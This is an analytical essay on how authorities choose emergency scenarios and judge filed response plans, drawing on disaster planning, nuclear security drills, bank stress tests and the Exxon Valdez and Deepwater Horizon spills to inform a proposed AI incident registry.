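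In the last column, practised skills work half as well in an unplanned crisis as in a planned one, instead of being useless. The value of the library is then q(n)[C(n) + 0.5(1 − C(n))], which peaks at two or three scenarios. Transferable skills therefore favour a smaller library, because leaving a crisis out does less harm.

The model treats all crises as equally harmful, which is its biggest omission. Suppose the tenth most likely type, which has a 1.2% chance of being next, does 100 times as much damage as any other. That type accounts for about 55% of the expected harm, but a library of the four most likely types leaves it out. If a successful response prevents all the damage and skills don't transfer between types, that library prevents about 27% of the expected harm. A library of the two most likely types and the tenth prevents about 68%, and adding more scenarios lowers that percentage.

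A rare catastrophe can be a reason to replace scenarios in the library rather than add more. This only works if the authority knows which rare event would be catastrophic. When it can't tell, there is a stronger case for a wider set of scenarios and for skills that would be useful in many crises.

None of these numbers is a recommendation. The probabilities are invented, real ones would be disputed, and one drill may teach much more than another.

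### Fifteen disasters for every American town

The United States has tried a broad scenario library. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005), a report for Congress, describes fifteen National Planning Scenarios that the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote in 2004. They range from a nuclear bomb in a large city to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Terrorists cause twelve of them, and the other three are an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. State, tribal and local governments were supposed to be able to respond to all fifteen, and they would have to comply with the new system to be eligible for federal preparedness grants, which were worth about $3.6 billion in 2005.

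The system's designers tried to avoid making every town write fifteen plans. According to an official fact sheet, *Strengthening National Preparedness*, officials used the scenarios to list the tasks that a major disaster might require, then defined the capabilities needed for those tasks. The fact sheet states that the scenarios are not "exhaustive or predictive".

This is capability-based planning. A capability is the combination of people, equipment, training and practice needed to do a particular job to a particular standard, such as treating a sudden rush of patients. The pandemic scenario has 300,000 people in hospital and the earthquake scenario has 100,000, so extra hospital capacity helps in both. The first version of the list had 36 capabilities, with different responsibilities for large, medium and small communities.

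Bea questions how anyone would test this. Many of the scenarios' loss estimates were as vague as "billions of dollars in economic impact", and a town can't measure its ambulance service against that. Officials also didn't expect any single community to perform every task, so it was unclear how they would decide whether a community was capable. Some skills don't carry over from one disaster to another. A fire crew trained only for floods won't know how to decontaminate nerve agent victims or to watch for a second group of attackers waiting for the rescuers.

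One of the fifteen scenarios was a hurricane that strikes a major city, kills 1,000 people and forces a million to leave. In August 2005, a few months after Bea's report, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people, and the response was notoriously poor. Having the right disaster in the library was plainly not enough, although the system was too new for Katrina to be a fair test of it.

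Congress then limited the size of the library by law. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the government to illustrate a broad range of hazards with "the minimum number of representative scenarios necessary" to define the tasks and capabilities. A new scenario therefore has to show a need that the existing ones don't. That seems a sensible rule for an AI library too, although the statute doesn't explain how to tell when the minimum has been reached.

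President Obama replaced the policy in March 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, from the same year, lists a "reduced focus on national planning scenarios" among the changes. A blog at Government Technology, a trade publication, said the scenarios still existed but the emphasis on them was "all but gone".

The old policy already used both scenarios and capabilities, so what changed was how much weight the scenarios carried. The Congressional Research Service cites Paul Davis, a defence analyst at the research organisation RAND, who had seen military planners develop "a fixation on particular enemies, particular wars, and particular assumptions about those wars". Davis wanted planners to build abilities that would suit many possible challenges, within a budget that forced them to choose. Without that limit, being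 ready for anything would only mean a longer list of things to prepare for.

None of this shows that the 2011 policy made Americans safer. The Congressional Research Service thought the policy's full effect might be hard to judge until real disasters had tested it.

### Equipment that doesn't depend on the cause

American nuclear plants have a more physical version of the same idea. After the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered them in March 2012 to prepare for an external disaster that knocks out grid power, backup generators and the normal source of cooling water. The industry responded with FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies".

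Operators would first rely on equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries. They would then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally bring in more from elsewhere, including from two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. A portable pump is equally useful after a flood, a tornado or an earthquake, so planners don't need a separate response for each. They still have to study each hazard to some extent, so that they don't store pumps where a flood would reach them.

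FLEX suits reactors because operators have the same job in almost any accident: keeping the fuel cool. AI emergencies have less in common. A stolen model and a chatbot that worsens its users' mental illness require different experts and remedies. But a few abilities would help in many cases: suspending accounts quickly, keeping records of what a model did, and reaching someone with authority at another company in the middle of the night. A registry could require companies to demonstrate these abilities once instead of describing them again in every plan.

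### A million ways to change lanes

Developers of automated vehicles have built enormous catalogues of scenarios because they can't wait for every dangerous situation to happen on the road. They test the software against these scenarios, mostly in simulation.

The German research project PEGASUS, which ended in 2019, described scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car cutting in from the next lane on a motorway. A logical scenario adds a range for each relevant quantity, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, so that a computer can run it. If six quantities can each take ten values, one functional scenario produces a million concrete scenarios.

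Computers can run a million lane-change scenarios, so the size of a scenario set is less of a problem in testing driving software than it is for people doing drills. But there is still no agreed way to measure coverage. A developer can report that its software passed every test in the catalogue, but it would need to know all the dangers on real roads to say what share of them those tests represent.

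The Good–Turing formula, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, is a partial remedy. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of an unrecorded type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a developer has recorded 100,000 traffic events and 50 types of event appeared only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 50/100,000, or 0.05%.

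This estimate is only partly reassuring, because it depends on how finely the developer sorts events into types and assumes that future driving will resemble recorded driving. It also measures how often something new will happen, not how many people it might kill. The formula would be almost useless for AI catastrophes, because too few cases have been recorded to count.

### What a scenario can teach a regulator

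Since every scenario uses up somebody's time, it ought to tell the authority something worth knowing. Parlatore and Philippon (2023), in *Designing Stress Scenarios*, treat the choice of scenarios as a problem of gathering information, with bank stress tests as their main example. The regulator doesn't know each bank's exposure, meaning how much the bank would lose if, say, property prices fell by a given amount. It describes a scenario to the banks, and each bank reports the loss it would expect. With a single source of risk,

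reported loss = severity × exposure + error

In a mild scenario, the error can be large enough to hide the exposure. A harsher scenario makes the exposure easier to see, but it also resembles the bank's data less, so the error grows. Parlatore and Philippon assume that beyond some point the error grows faster than the severity. The regulator uses a Kalman filter to combine the banks' answers with what it already believed. This is a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, and it gives more weight to the precise ones.

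In their calibration to US banks, the typical error is 0.55 + 0.11s² percentage points of loss, where s is the scenario's severity in standard deviations from normal conditions. The regulator's initial uncertainty about an exposure is 0.6 points. In a simplified calculation with one source of risk, a scenario of one standard deviation reduces this uncertainty to 0.44 and a scenario of two reduces it to 0.38. More extreme scenarios reduce it less, to 0.42 at four standard deviations and 0.47 at six, which makes the most extreme scenario the least informative of the four.

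The full calibration uses economic growth and property prices, and the best scenarios lie between one and two standard deviations from normal on each variable. If errors didn't grow with severity, the regulator would learn most from the harshest possible scenario.

As a rough rule, then, extreme scenarios are useful in an AI library when the question has a factual answer. "Can you disconnect every server running this model within an hour?" is such a question, and the answer gets no vaguer if the imagined emergency gets worse. A regulator would learn little from forty answers to "What would your customers do if AI agents had shut down half the country's banks?", because the answers would be guesses.

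What the regulator can do with the answers matters even more. Suppose a bank would lose $3 million on houses and $1 million on offices in a crash, or the reverse. If the regulator can only set the bank's total capital, it has no reason to find out which, because the bank needs enough to cover $4 million either way, but it has a good reason to ask if it can restrict lending on houses.

Parlatore and Philippon find that this difference is large. When the regulator can adjust only overall capital requirements, what it learns from the tests is worth less than 7% of the benefit of making bank capital 10% cheaper. When it can act against particular risks, the information is worth roughly ten times as much. These figures depend on their calibration, but they report that the gap persisted when they varied it.

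An authority could apply the same test to each AI scenario by asking how companies' plans might change what it does. If it would do the same thing in response to every plausible plan, companies needn't file one for that scenario.

In the model, a more uncertain regulator can do best by concentrating its test on fewer risks, and a regulator should also give more weight to risks that several banks are likely to share. The second result is another reason to write scenarios about the failure of a shared resource.

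Parlatore and Philippon leave the number of scenarios to later work because it depends on what each extra scenario costs. They also assume that banks answer truthfully, partly because a regulator can compare one bank's estimates with another's. An overconfident response plan would be harder to spot by comparing companies, especially if every company were overconfident.

### Keeping a long list and a short one

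There is still a good case for breadth, because an authority needs more scenarios than it will use in order to select the most useful ones. Analysing a scenario takes far fewer resources than rehearsing it, so the authority can keep a large library for analysis and a small one for drills.

Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, starts with candidate plans rather than a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the futures where it fails have in common. They then revise the plan and run it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the plan that suits it best. Mengesha argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to deadlock, because people can't agree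 on the forecast, or to a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

Suppose an authority simulates 500 thefts of an AI model. It varies the time of day, the number of copies, the cloud providers involved and the delay before the developer notices. A cloud provider's plan to suspend the thief's accounts fails in 90 of the simulations. In 80 of these, the thief was using at least two providers and the developer took more than six hours to notice. The authority now has a reason to choose one scenario for a drill, in which the thief uses two providers and the developer notices late.

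As with STPA, the result depends on what people include at the start. The method doesn't require agreement on how likely each future is, which makes it easier to start but means someone must still decide which failures are worth preventing.

The US disaster agency has used a simpler version of the long and short lists. According to FEMA (2020), it drew up a preliminary list of 59 threats and hazards for its 2019 national risk assessment, then consulted experts to choose nine scenarios. It chose those that would most challenge the country's capabilities rather than simply the likeliest.

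The agency also defined 29 standard measures of a disaster's effects, such as how many people die or need shelter, and 22 specific, measurable targets for what the country should be able to do. These partly address Bea's complaint about vague losses. For example, a city can compare its number of shelter beds with the number of people who would need one.

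## Why do filed plans create more confidence than they deserve?

Oil companies had filed plans for very large spills, and government agencies had approved them, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Both responses fell far short of what the companies had promised, even though neither spill was far bigger than they had imagined.

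### Fantasy documents

After the Alaskan spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke went to Valdez, the town where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends. In the public library, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil worker that the plans "read like fantasy documents", and the phrase became the central idea of his book *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke tells this story in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press), which he wrote during the BP spill.

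A fantasy document is a plan for an emergency that nobody has learned to handle. It can reassure regulators, courts and neighbours that somebody has the danger under control, even though it can't guide responders.

Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, thinks its key contribution is explaining how organisations turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. At first, nobody knows what a rare disaster would look like or what would work against it. Managers then pick a more common disaster that they handle well and argue that the rare one resembles it. This lets them borrow the methods, and some of the confidence, they gained from the common one.

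Electricity companies often repair storm damage, and they have based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans for natural disasters. But a nuclear accident could require evacuating hundreds of thousands of people from somewhere as crowded as Long Island, which a storm usually doesn't, and emergency workers may leave their posts to look after their own families. The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war specified who would replace dead managers and what transport they could use, but members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

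Clarke thinks oil companies did something similar. Their planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to huge spills. An AI developer could make this mistake by treating the theft of its best model as a larger version of the password thefts its security team handles every week.

According to the book, regulators, local governments, consultants, courts and protest groups all help to produce these plans. It doesn't present them as a trick by a few powerful people. A regulator that has to approve a plan before work can begin may also find a fantasy document convenient.

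Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for wavering between two claims. In some places fantasy documents seem to make no difference to what organisations do, and in others they make disasters more likely or more harmful because people who believe in the plan become less vigilant. Guillén suspects that the second claim is correct but wanted better evidence for it. Alaska provides a little evidence. The pipeline company there once had a team that worked only on preparing for and responding to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties. However, the company had become very confident that the whole system was safe, so it's hard to say how much the plan contributed to the change.

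### What Alyeska promised and what arrived

Alyeska, owned by seven oil companies, ran the pipeline and had accepted responsibility for the first response to any spill in Prince William Sound. Perhaps two-thirds of its 248-page contingency plan was maps and equipment lists. The plan had one scenario for a spill of 4,000 barrels and another for 200,000. Alyeska included the larger scenario because state regulators insisted, gave it two pages, and called such a spill "highly unlikely".

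Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez struck a reef and spilled about 258,000 barrels of oil (nearly 11 million gallons). The table compares Alyeska's plan with the response, using figures from Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989) and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990). Boom is a floating barrier that holds oil in place, and dispersants are chemicals that break oil into droplets.

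| | Alyeska's plan for 200,000 barrels | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Summer daylight, good visibility, wind of 5 knots | A night in March, with winds of 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Equipment barge reaches the ship | 5 hours | About 15 hours |
| Boom surrounds the ship | Boom at the site within 5 hours | At least 35 hours |
| Aircraft ready to spray dispersant | 9 to 17 hours | Not ready in the first 24 hours |

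The barge was late because it was empty. Alyeska was about to replace it and had taken off 7,000 feet of boom. Workers spent ten hours in the dark and in poor weather finding and loading equipment. The plan allowed two and a half hours for this work. The Safety Board pointed out that Alyeska could have met its timetable only if the barge had already been loaded.

It also concluded that the lost ten hours made no material difference, because the spill was too big. Clarke also doubts that any amount of boom could have contained it, although some people in Alaska thought a faster response could have worked during the first two days, when the water was calm. An effective response would have needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, and 4,000 were available on the day of the accident.

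The plan therefore had two faults: Alyeska couldn't carry it out on time, and it probably wouldn't have worked even if Alyeska had. A timed drill would have revealed the first fault. An official could have found the second without a site visit, by asking how much dispersant a 200,000-barrel spill would need and how much Alyeska had.

Alyeska predicted it would recover half of the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore. According to Clarke's 2010 comment, nobody had ever recovered as much as 20% of a spill on open water.

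*Adequacy of Preparation and Response Related to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains part of the mismatch. Alyeska had assembled people and equipment only for the most likely accident. In its plan, it put the most likely spill from a moving tanker at 1,000 barrels, less than half of 1% of what the Exxon Valdez lost. The state had required Alyeska to write about a big spill but not to buy equipment for one.

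Alaska's environmental regulator had approved the plan. Its commissioner said afterwards that regulators "placed too much trust in industry". A Coast Guard vice-admiral's first response to news of the accident was "That's impossible", because "we have the perfect system".

*A Report to the President* blamed the complacency that followed more than 8,700 oil shipments through the Sound without a serious incident. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. If each voyage had a 1 in 2,900 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing 8,700 voyages without one. At roughly 725 shipments a year over about 12 years, the record couldn't rule out an average of one disaster every four years or so.

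### BP's walruses

BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico was 582 pages long, with another 52 pages for the Deepwater Horizon site. Pritchard, Lush and Mohr (2010), in *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed*, reported that BP had listed a professor who died in 2005 as a wildlife expert. The plan's "sensitive biological resources" included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live near the Gulf. Several phone numbers for other specialists were wrong, and the numbers for two offices that were supposed to help stranded marine mammals no longer worked.

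BP's estimate of how much oil could spill matters more than these mistakes, which don't prove that it lacked boats or boom. *Another information gap in the Gulf* (Legal Planet, 2010) noted that BP's worst case for an exploratory well was a blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day. That was more than four times the actual average flow of roughly 56,000 barrels a day, based on a release of about 4.9 million barrels in 87 days.

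BP also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. At that rate, they could have collected the entire spill in ten days. The government estimated that skimmers collected only about 3% of the oil. They averaged about 1,700 barrels a day, roughly a third of 1% of the claimed capacity.

The shortfall came despite a response that involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels by the day the well stopped flowing. Skimmers can collect only the oil they reach, and by then the oil had spread over a huge area.

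BP's plan never discussed how to stop a deepwater blowout, according to a review by PEER, a group that supports public employees working on environmental issues. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that neither industry nor government had been prepared to contain one, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reported that the commission's staff also asked five major oil companies what they had invested in clean-up technology, and had trouble identifying any specific resources.

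BP's plan resembled those of other large oil companies. *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* (Mufson and Eilperin, 2010) describes a congressional hearing on five companies' plans, all written by the same small contractor in Texas. Each plan was more than 500 pages long and used the same reassuring language. Three gave a phone number for the dead professor, and four discussed protecting walruses. The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, had approved all five.

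Some similarity between plans is reasonable, because companies that drill in the same sea may hire the same response boats and have no reason to describe them differently. The references to walruses, though, suggest that text was copied from one plan to another without anyone checking whether it applied to the Gulf. They also suggest that the officials who approved thousands of pages either didn't read them closely or didn't think such errors mattered.

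The five plans also looked like stronger evidence than they were, because one contractor had concluded that the companies could handle an enormous spill and sold that conclusion to all five. An official who reads the same claim in five companies' plans may think that five groups of engineers reached it separately.

An AI registry could easily have this problem. If every large developer hired the same consultants, registry staff comparing the filings would find few contradictions and might mistake this for good coordination. The staff could check by asking each company's duty officer to explain the plan without the consultants in the room.

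### Checks that can't find bad news

A regulator's approval often fails to correct a company's optimism. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, explains why in *The Audit Society* (1997). The quality of an organisation's work can be expensive or impossible to observe, so auditors check its procedures and records instead. Organisations learn to produce the records auditors want, which reassures everyone even if the work hasn't improved.

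It's much easier to check that a spill plan has a chapter on wildlife, for example, than to find out whether anyone is ready to rescue the wildlife. An official with 500 pages to review and a deadline will probably check only that the chapter exists.

Disaster researchers use the term "paper plan syndrome" for the belief that an organisation is prepared once it has written a plan. Erik Auf der Heide, an emergency physician, described when this belief is wrong in *Disaster Response* (1989). The planners may have made false assumptions about what happens in disasters, or written the plan without the other organisations they would need. The plan may come without money, equipment or training, and its intended users may not know what is in it. Alyeska's plan had at least two of these faults, since its planners assumed good weather and flawless communication and it didn't come with enough equipment.

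Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, say that an individual safety check suffers from "probative blindness" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The term applies only when someone carried out a specific safety activity, people expected it to provide new information, and the organisation's beliefs about safety did not change as a result. This excludes checks that nobody carried out and checks that revealed a danger which managers then ignored.

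They searched official reports on four accidents and failures for activities of this kind. One of the simplest examples comes from the Boeing 787, which had two serious battery failures in January 2013. The battery's manufacturer had scanned every battery for stray particles and wrinkles, but at settings too coarse to show them. Fewer than 1% of batteries failed the inspection. A pass provided no information about those defects, because a battery that had them would also have passed.

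Boeing's safety assessment put the chance of a battery cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. The battery maker had based its conclusions partly on a single documented test, in which it drove a nail into a cell. Another supplier used those conclusions in its own analysis, Boeing reviewed that analysis, and the aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Later reviewers could see that others had found the battery safe, but this mostly meant that the others had trusted the same test.

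People can also see a warning and explain it away. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew reduced the pressure in the drill pipe to test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. The pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failure. The crew blamed the rise on an effect elsewhere in the equipment, repeated the test on a different pipe, and decided the well had passed.

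Some filed documents even omit risks that officials have been warned about. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and industry representatives warned officials about poorly trained installers and the risk of electrocution. Officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants and wrote a risk register that left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died within a few months.

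Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make these failures more likely, and several often apply to filed plans. A company may file mainly to comply with the law, success means the regulator finds no problems, and it can be hard to respond to a problem once a drilling rig is waiting at nearly a million dollars a day.

They chose cases where something had gone badly wrong, knew how each one had ended, and didn't compare them with similar projects that went well. They therefore call their claims about causes cautious hypotheses. Their examples are mostly tests, inspections and risk analyses, but extending the idea to response plans seems fair when a regulator approves nearly every plan it receives, since the review then rarely changes what anyone believes.

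### How much a filed plan should change a regulator's mind

A filed plan can be weak evidence that a company is ready for an emergency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 companies could really carry out an emergency response. Before seeing any plans, a regulator should think that any given company has a 50% chance of being ready.

Writing an acceptable plan isn't very hard, so 95% of the capable companies manage it, and so do 90% of the incapable ones. The regulator receives 95 acceptable plans from capable companies and 90 from incapable ones. The chance that a company with an acceptable plan is ready is therefore

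95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%

The filed plans have raised the regulator's confidence that a company is ready by about one percentage point. If the regulator treats all 185 companies as ready, it will be wrong about 90 of them.

Now suppose the regulator runs a drill that 80% of capable companies pass and only 20% of incapable ones do. The chance that a company which passes is ready is

80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

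The drill is better evidence than the plan, even though capable companies fail it more often. The strength of the evidence depends on the pass rate for capable companies divided by the rate for incapable ones, called the likelihood ratio. This is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the plan and 80/20, or 4, for the drill. To raise its confidence that a company is capable from 50% to 80% through filings alone, the regulator would need about 26 acceptable plans from that company, each providing independent evidence, which copies of one contractor's text would not do.

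The table adds a few more possibilities, including a detailed plan that proves the company has the resources it lists, for example with signed contracts and a recent inventory. The assumption is that 95% of capable companies could file such a plan, but only 30% of incapable ones could.

| What the regulator learns | Share of capable companies | Share of incapable companies | Chance the company is ready, if it was 50% before | Chance the company is ready, if it was 10% before |
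|---|---|---|---|---|
| It filed an acceptable plan | 95% | 90% | 51% | 10.5% |
| It failed to file one | 5% | 10% | 33% | 5% |
| It filed a plan with proof of resources | 95% | 30% | 76% | 26% |
| It passed the drill | 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| It failed the drill | 20% | 80% | 20% | 3% |

A regulator learns more from a missing plan than from an acceptable one. This is a decent reason to require plans, because the few companies that can't produce one probably deserve an inspection. The table also suggests that a filing can be nearly as informative as a drill if the regulator requires evidence that an unready company can't easily produce. Alyeska, for example, would have had trouble proving that it had 500,000 gallons of dispersant.

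The last column is a warning for new industries. If only one company in ten is ready to begin with, a company that passes this fairly good drill still has only a 31% chance of being ready. A second, independent pass would raise that to 64%.

Real pass rates will differ, and a drill that most incapable companies pass would tell the regulator little more than the filed plan does. The calculation also assumes that having to file a plan doesn't change a company's readiness. If the requirement led 20 of the 100 incapable companies to buy equipment and train people, 120 of the 200 would be ready, and the chance that a company with an acceptable plan is ready would rise from 51% to 61%. Nearly all of that gain would come from the companies' improvement, not from the regulator's ability to tell which companies are ready.

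### What people learn by planning

Defenders of planning often reply that the document is the least important part. While writing the plan, people meet those they would have to work with in an emergency. They find out who has boats, who can approve spending and which of their assumptions are wrong. They keep this knowledge even if the emergency differs from the one in the plan.

Clarke wouldn't dismiss this, since according to Guillén his book describes several disasters that realistic planning made less harmful. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* also says that the system Congress set up after the Exxon Valdez spill had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year. But the same system was badly prepared for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well. Handling that many spills helps responders get to know one another and gives them many chances to correct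 a bad plan, but it may give them no practice with a deepwater blowout.

The reply is most convincing when the people who would respond do the planning themselves. When a contractor writes plans for five oil companies, much of the learning goes to the contractor's staff, who won't be making the decisions in an emergency. Keeping in touch afterwards also matters, because a contact is only useful while the person is alive and still has the job.

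People can also learn the wrong thing from planning together. In 1988 the oil company ARCO ran a simulated spill in Alaska with the Coast Guard, the state and local officials. Partway through, ARCO took over the clean-up from Alyeska, using a procedure the state had approved. The Safety Board reported that the federal official in charge of the response apparently assumed from this drill that Exxon would do the same.

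But ARCO was the only company with an approved procedure for taking over. Exxon had twice submitted clean-up plans, but the state returned them because it didn't require them. Alyeska had an understanding with Exxon about who would handle a major spill, but hadn't included it in its written procedures. This informal arrangement was of some use, since Exxon announced soon after the accident that it would take responsibility, and its team reached Valdez that afternoon. But the handover wasn't quick, and the official had learned how a different company worked.

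Contacts also don't help much if nobody feels free to act. One official told Clarke that people responded to the spill like an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive for advice.

The fishers of Prince William Sound did better without a filed plan. Alyeska had written that it would protect Sawmill Bay, which had an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of even a 4,000-barrel spill, but for several days no major organisation did. The fishers asked Exxon and then the state for help, gave up, and pooled their money to buy boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, which saved the bay. Clarke credits their freedom from bureaucracy, but knowing the water and one another presumably helped too.

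The benefits of planning together for an AI registry would depend on who takes part. If each developer's lawyers send a confidential document to the authority, the engineers at the developer and the cloud provider still won't know each other when a model is stolen. They would learn more by writing the relevant page together, calling each other's emergency numbers, and doing so again whenever the people on duty change.

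## How often do approved plans fail when they are tested?

Nobody has a general failure rate for approved plans, because regulators test few of them and often keep the results private. The most complete count comes from American nuclear plants in the 1990s, where nearly half the guard forces lost to mock attackers. Elsewhere the samples are smaller, the tests are easier, or the results only show whether the plan is well written.

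### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested plant security in the 1990s through its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation. Mock attackers attacked the plant in an exercise similar to laser tag. They won if they could simulate destroying enough safety equipment to stop the reactor core from being cooled.

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had won at 27 of them, or 47%. These figures come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, but its total fits a press release in which the NRC (1998) counted 11 facilities still to be evaluated. Depending on the results at those 11, the failure rate for the whole industry would have been between 40% and 56%.

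Owners had strengthened their security before the tests, so the guards on an ordinary night might well have done worse. The programme also nearly disappeared. According to the November 1998 press release, the Commission's chairman had ordered staff to reinstate it.

Federal law now requires mock attacks, and the published results look far better. The Commission ran 23 of these inspections in 2012, each with at least two exercises. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* reports that the attackers in one exercise simulated destroying everything on their target list. That is one defeat in at least 46 exercises, or about 2%. Daily Energy Insider's *NRC releases unclassified report on nuclear security inspections in 2017* reports that three defences were only "marginal" that year.

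Much of this improvement is probably real, since plants spent heavily on security after the attacks of September 2001. But the fall from 47% to 2% overstates it, because the 47% is a share of plants and the 2% is a share of exercises. Counted by inspection, the 2012 rate is about 4%. The Commission also sets the strength of the mock attackers and can change it.

In the modern inspections, inspectors first run tabletop drills to look for weak points in the plant's defences, then use what they learn to design the attacks. They learn more from the attacks, which are the expensive part of the test, because the attackers target likely weak points. Other regulators could copy this approach.

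The public learns little from the results, however. According to Power Magazine, the unclassified version of the annual report doesn't name plants or describe specific weaknesses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the same plant has failed twice, though there are good reasons not to publish a guard force's mistakes. Nor can they work out how often the guards lost from the NRC's broader security statistics, which also cover cybersecurity, access control and maintenance. In 2025 the NRC made 64 findings in 162 security inspections. Findings fell 48% from the year before and inspections only 10%, so the drop in findings isn't mainly due to fewer inspections.

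### Surprise oil spills

U.S. Coast Guard officers test spill plans by arriving unannounced at an oil terminal or ship, describing an imaginary spill, and timing the response. The Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) sets quotas that total about 140 exercises a year across 41 port zones. Most zones must run four, while Valdez, where the response to the 1989 Alaskan spill went badly, must run one.

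Boom has to be in place within an hour and skimmers within two. Equipment on the dock earns no credit, so Alyeska's empty barge would have failed this part of the test. The rule is sensible because a company can own plenty of boom and still be unable to use it.

But the imaginary spill is small. The rules call it an average most probable discharge and cap it at 50 barrels. The Exxon Valdez spilled about 5,000 times that amount. Officers may also allow extra time, because the deadlines are legally planning assumptions, not performance standards. Passing usefully shows that a company can respond to a common accident, but it is little evidence of how the company would handle the rare one that most worries the public.

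The exercises also don't test whether a contractor could help several companies at once. The U.S. Coast Guard (2017) forbade its units from using simultaneous exercises to strain a spill contractor, on the grounds that it had no authority to test this. If five terminals on one river all name the same contractor, each could pass its own exercise and four of them could still be left without boats after a hurricane.

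Under U.S. Coast Guard (2024) rules, a ship that passes a Coast Guard exercise doesn't have to take part in another for 36 months, and other ships under the same plan get credit in that port zone. The exemption gives operators a reason to pass, but operators also know when they won't face a surprise exercise, and the credit extends to crews who may never have deployed a boom together.

Coast Guard units report to the Department of Homeland Security, as a performance measure, the exercises they conduct and the exercises that companies pass (U.S. Coast Guard, 2018). The yearly instructions don't include a national pass rate, and individual results are mixed. A petroleum company in Guam passed in May 2024, the U.S. Coast Guard (2024) announced. *Coast Guard Drills*, published by the local industry group CAER, relays a lieutenant's account of two facilities on a river that both failed at the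 first attempt because their spill crews took too long to get onto the water. These two failures are weak evidence of a low pass rate, because even if 70% of facilities could pass, two chosen at random would both fail about one time in eleven.

A different federal regulator runs its own surprise exercises offshore, and some are much less demanding. Ocean News & Technology's *BSEE Conducts Unannounced Oil Spill Response Exercise in Gulf of Mexico* describes one in which a pipeline company had to actually notify the authorities but only simulated the rest of its response. This kind of exercise can test whether managers answer the phone and make sensible decisions, but not whether the boats in the plan exist. An exercise with real equipment can reveal problems that the plan left out. POGO's *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities* describes one in which responders unexpectedly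 encountered shallow water. The official report it discusses also mentions "over-coaching" in some exercises, which suggests that participants were helped with their answers.

### Approval by paperwork

Most spill plans never face a surprise exercise. GAO's *Vessel Response Plans* (2020) describes how the Coast Guard approves ships' plans. An office of three Coast Guard staff and ten contractors compares about 3,000 plans with a checklist. They confirm, for instance, that each plan names a spill contractor and includes a letter in which the company certifies that its own plan meets the rules.

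From 2011 to 2013, Coast Guard officers visited some of the salvage and firefighting companies named in these plans to see whether their people and equipment were where they were supposed to be. The Coast Guard stopped the visits in 2014, when a new rule raised the number of plans from about 600 to 3,000 and it had no additional staff to check them.

In 2017 the office began a cheaper check, done entirely in writing. Officials send the company an imaginary fire or wreck, and the company has five business days to describe what it would do. By December 2019 the office had checked 71 plans this way, or about 2%. At two a month, checking them all would take 125 years.

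The written checks may also be so easy that no one fails them. Rear Admiral Anthony Vogt, then in charge of the Coast Guard's response policy, reported that 58 checks had produced satisfactory results. But the salvage and firefighting companies GAO interviewed said the checks gave little assurance that a plan would work, even though stricter checks would presumably make more work for them. They thought the Coast Guard should study how they had done in real incidents.

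GAO found a more basic problem in the contracts. A ship's plan names a salvage company, which may rely on tugboats that normally do other work. Some tugboat operators had agreed to help only "as available". The Coast Guard checked that the ship had a contract with the salvage company, but not the salvage company's contracts with tugboat operators. Officials told GAO that making tugboats drop other jobs in an emergency could be prohibitively expensive. If so, the plan should state that a tugboat might not come.

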